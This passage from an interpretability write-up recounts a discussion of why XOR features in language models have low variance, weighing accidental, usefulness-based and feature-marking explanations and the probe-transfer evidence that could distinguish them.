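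A minimal case shows how this could work. Suppose a model writes a feature with weight α and later reads it with weight r, so that the feature's effect on the output is g = αr. If training penalizes α² + r², the penalty for a given g is smallest when both weights are √g. The feature's variance, α², then equals g. A useful XOR that needs a tenth of a basic feature's effect would therefore have a tenth of the variance.

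But an XOR with no effect would get none, and Marks raised this difficulty. The XORs he measured seemed to have no use, so he thought an explanation based on usefulness would have to be subtler. A model might learn to compute many XORs indiscriminately if it had no way to identify the helpful ones in advance. He still saw a problem, because a model that computes XORs of everything would also compute XORs of XORs, unless something determined which directions to leave out.

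One version of this idea limits the indiscriminate computing to early layers. A commenter argued that early layers have little information about what the rest of the model will need, so they might compute many combinations for later layers to select from. If so, useless XORs should fade as a model approaches perfect prediction, or if researchers train it to be sparse or to imitate a larger model with fewer resources. Removing these XORs might also harm the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Marks had a similar hypothesis, but pointed out that it would explain the XOR of "Alice" and "not" more easily than XORs with truth, because a model has to work out truth over several layers.

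Shah expected models to compute some XORs because they are useful and to produce the rest by accident. This division is plausible, since the XOR of truth and negation can be as prominent as truth itself, which would be unlikely to happen by accident in a layer with many inputs. But usefulness alone can't determine variance, because Lampinen and colleagues found a tenfold difference in variance between two features that were equally necessary for their network's task.

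### Does a model mark its basic features?

Marks's remaining suggestion was that a model records which features are basic. It would then weaken the XORs it computes and strengthen new features that should be basic. If this were true, researchers who found the record could use it to list the model's basic features, which would be very useful. Marks thought the idea was too neat to be likely.

Two replies suggested that a model may not need a separate record of which features are derived. Shah argued that basic features would be more salient than XORs by default, because accidental XORs decay and the other XORs are less useful. Another commenter suggested that a model could write derived features more weakly, so that their magnitude would be the only record.

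Marks answered that some derived features, such as truth, should have high salience, so something in the model must distinguish them from the rest. He was willing to call this tracking if the difference is that larger weights compute them. Shah accepted the term but didn't find the fact surprising. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "tracking", because a difference in weights needs no separate marking step. A stronger version of the idea would predict a signal that researchers could alter to make many features more or less salient at once, but nobody in the discussion reported one.

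### What would tell the explanations apart

All three explanations predict that most XORs have low variance, so finding low variance doesn't distinguish between them. They differ more on which XORs should be strong. If XORs are accidents, nearly every pair of salient features should have one, its strength should depend on how salient the two features are, and three-way XORs should be much weaker. If XORs exist because they are useful, their strength should vary with the task and peak around the layers that use the combination.

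Accidental and useful XORs can also differ in noise. In the random ReLU layer, the noise is about equal along the a and XOR directions, so an accidental XOR has a low signal-to-noise ratio as well as low variance. LDA should then transfer about as well as a mean-difference probe. It would transfer much worse than that probe if a model stored a useful XOR with low variance but very little noise.

A mean-difference probe responds to variance regardless of what produced it. For that probe, the XOR's low variance is both a by-product of how the XOR arose and the immediate reason for good transfer. An accidental XOR would do little harm to a probe that adjusts for noise, even if someone rescaled the XOR to have as much variance as the basic feature.
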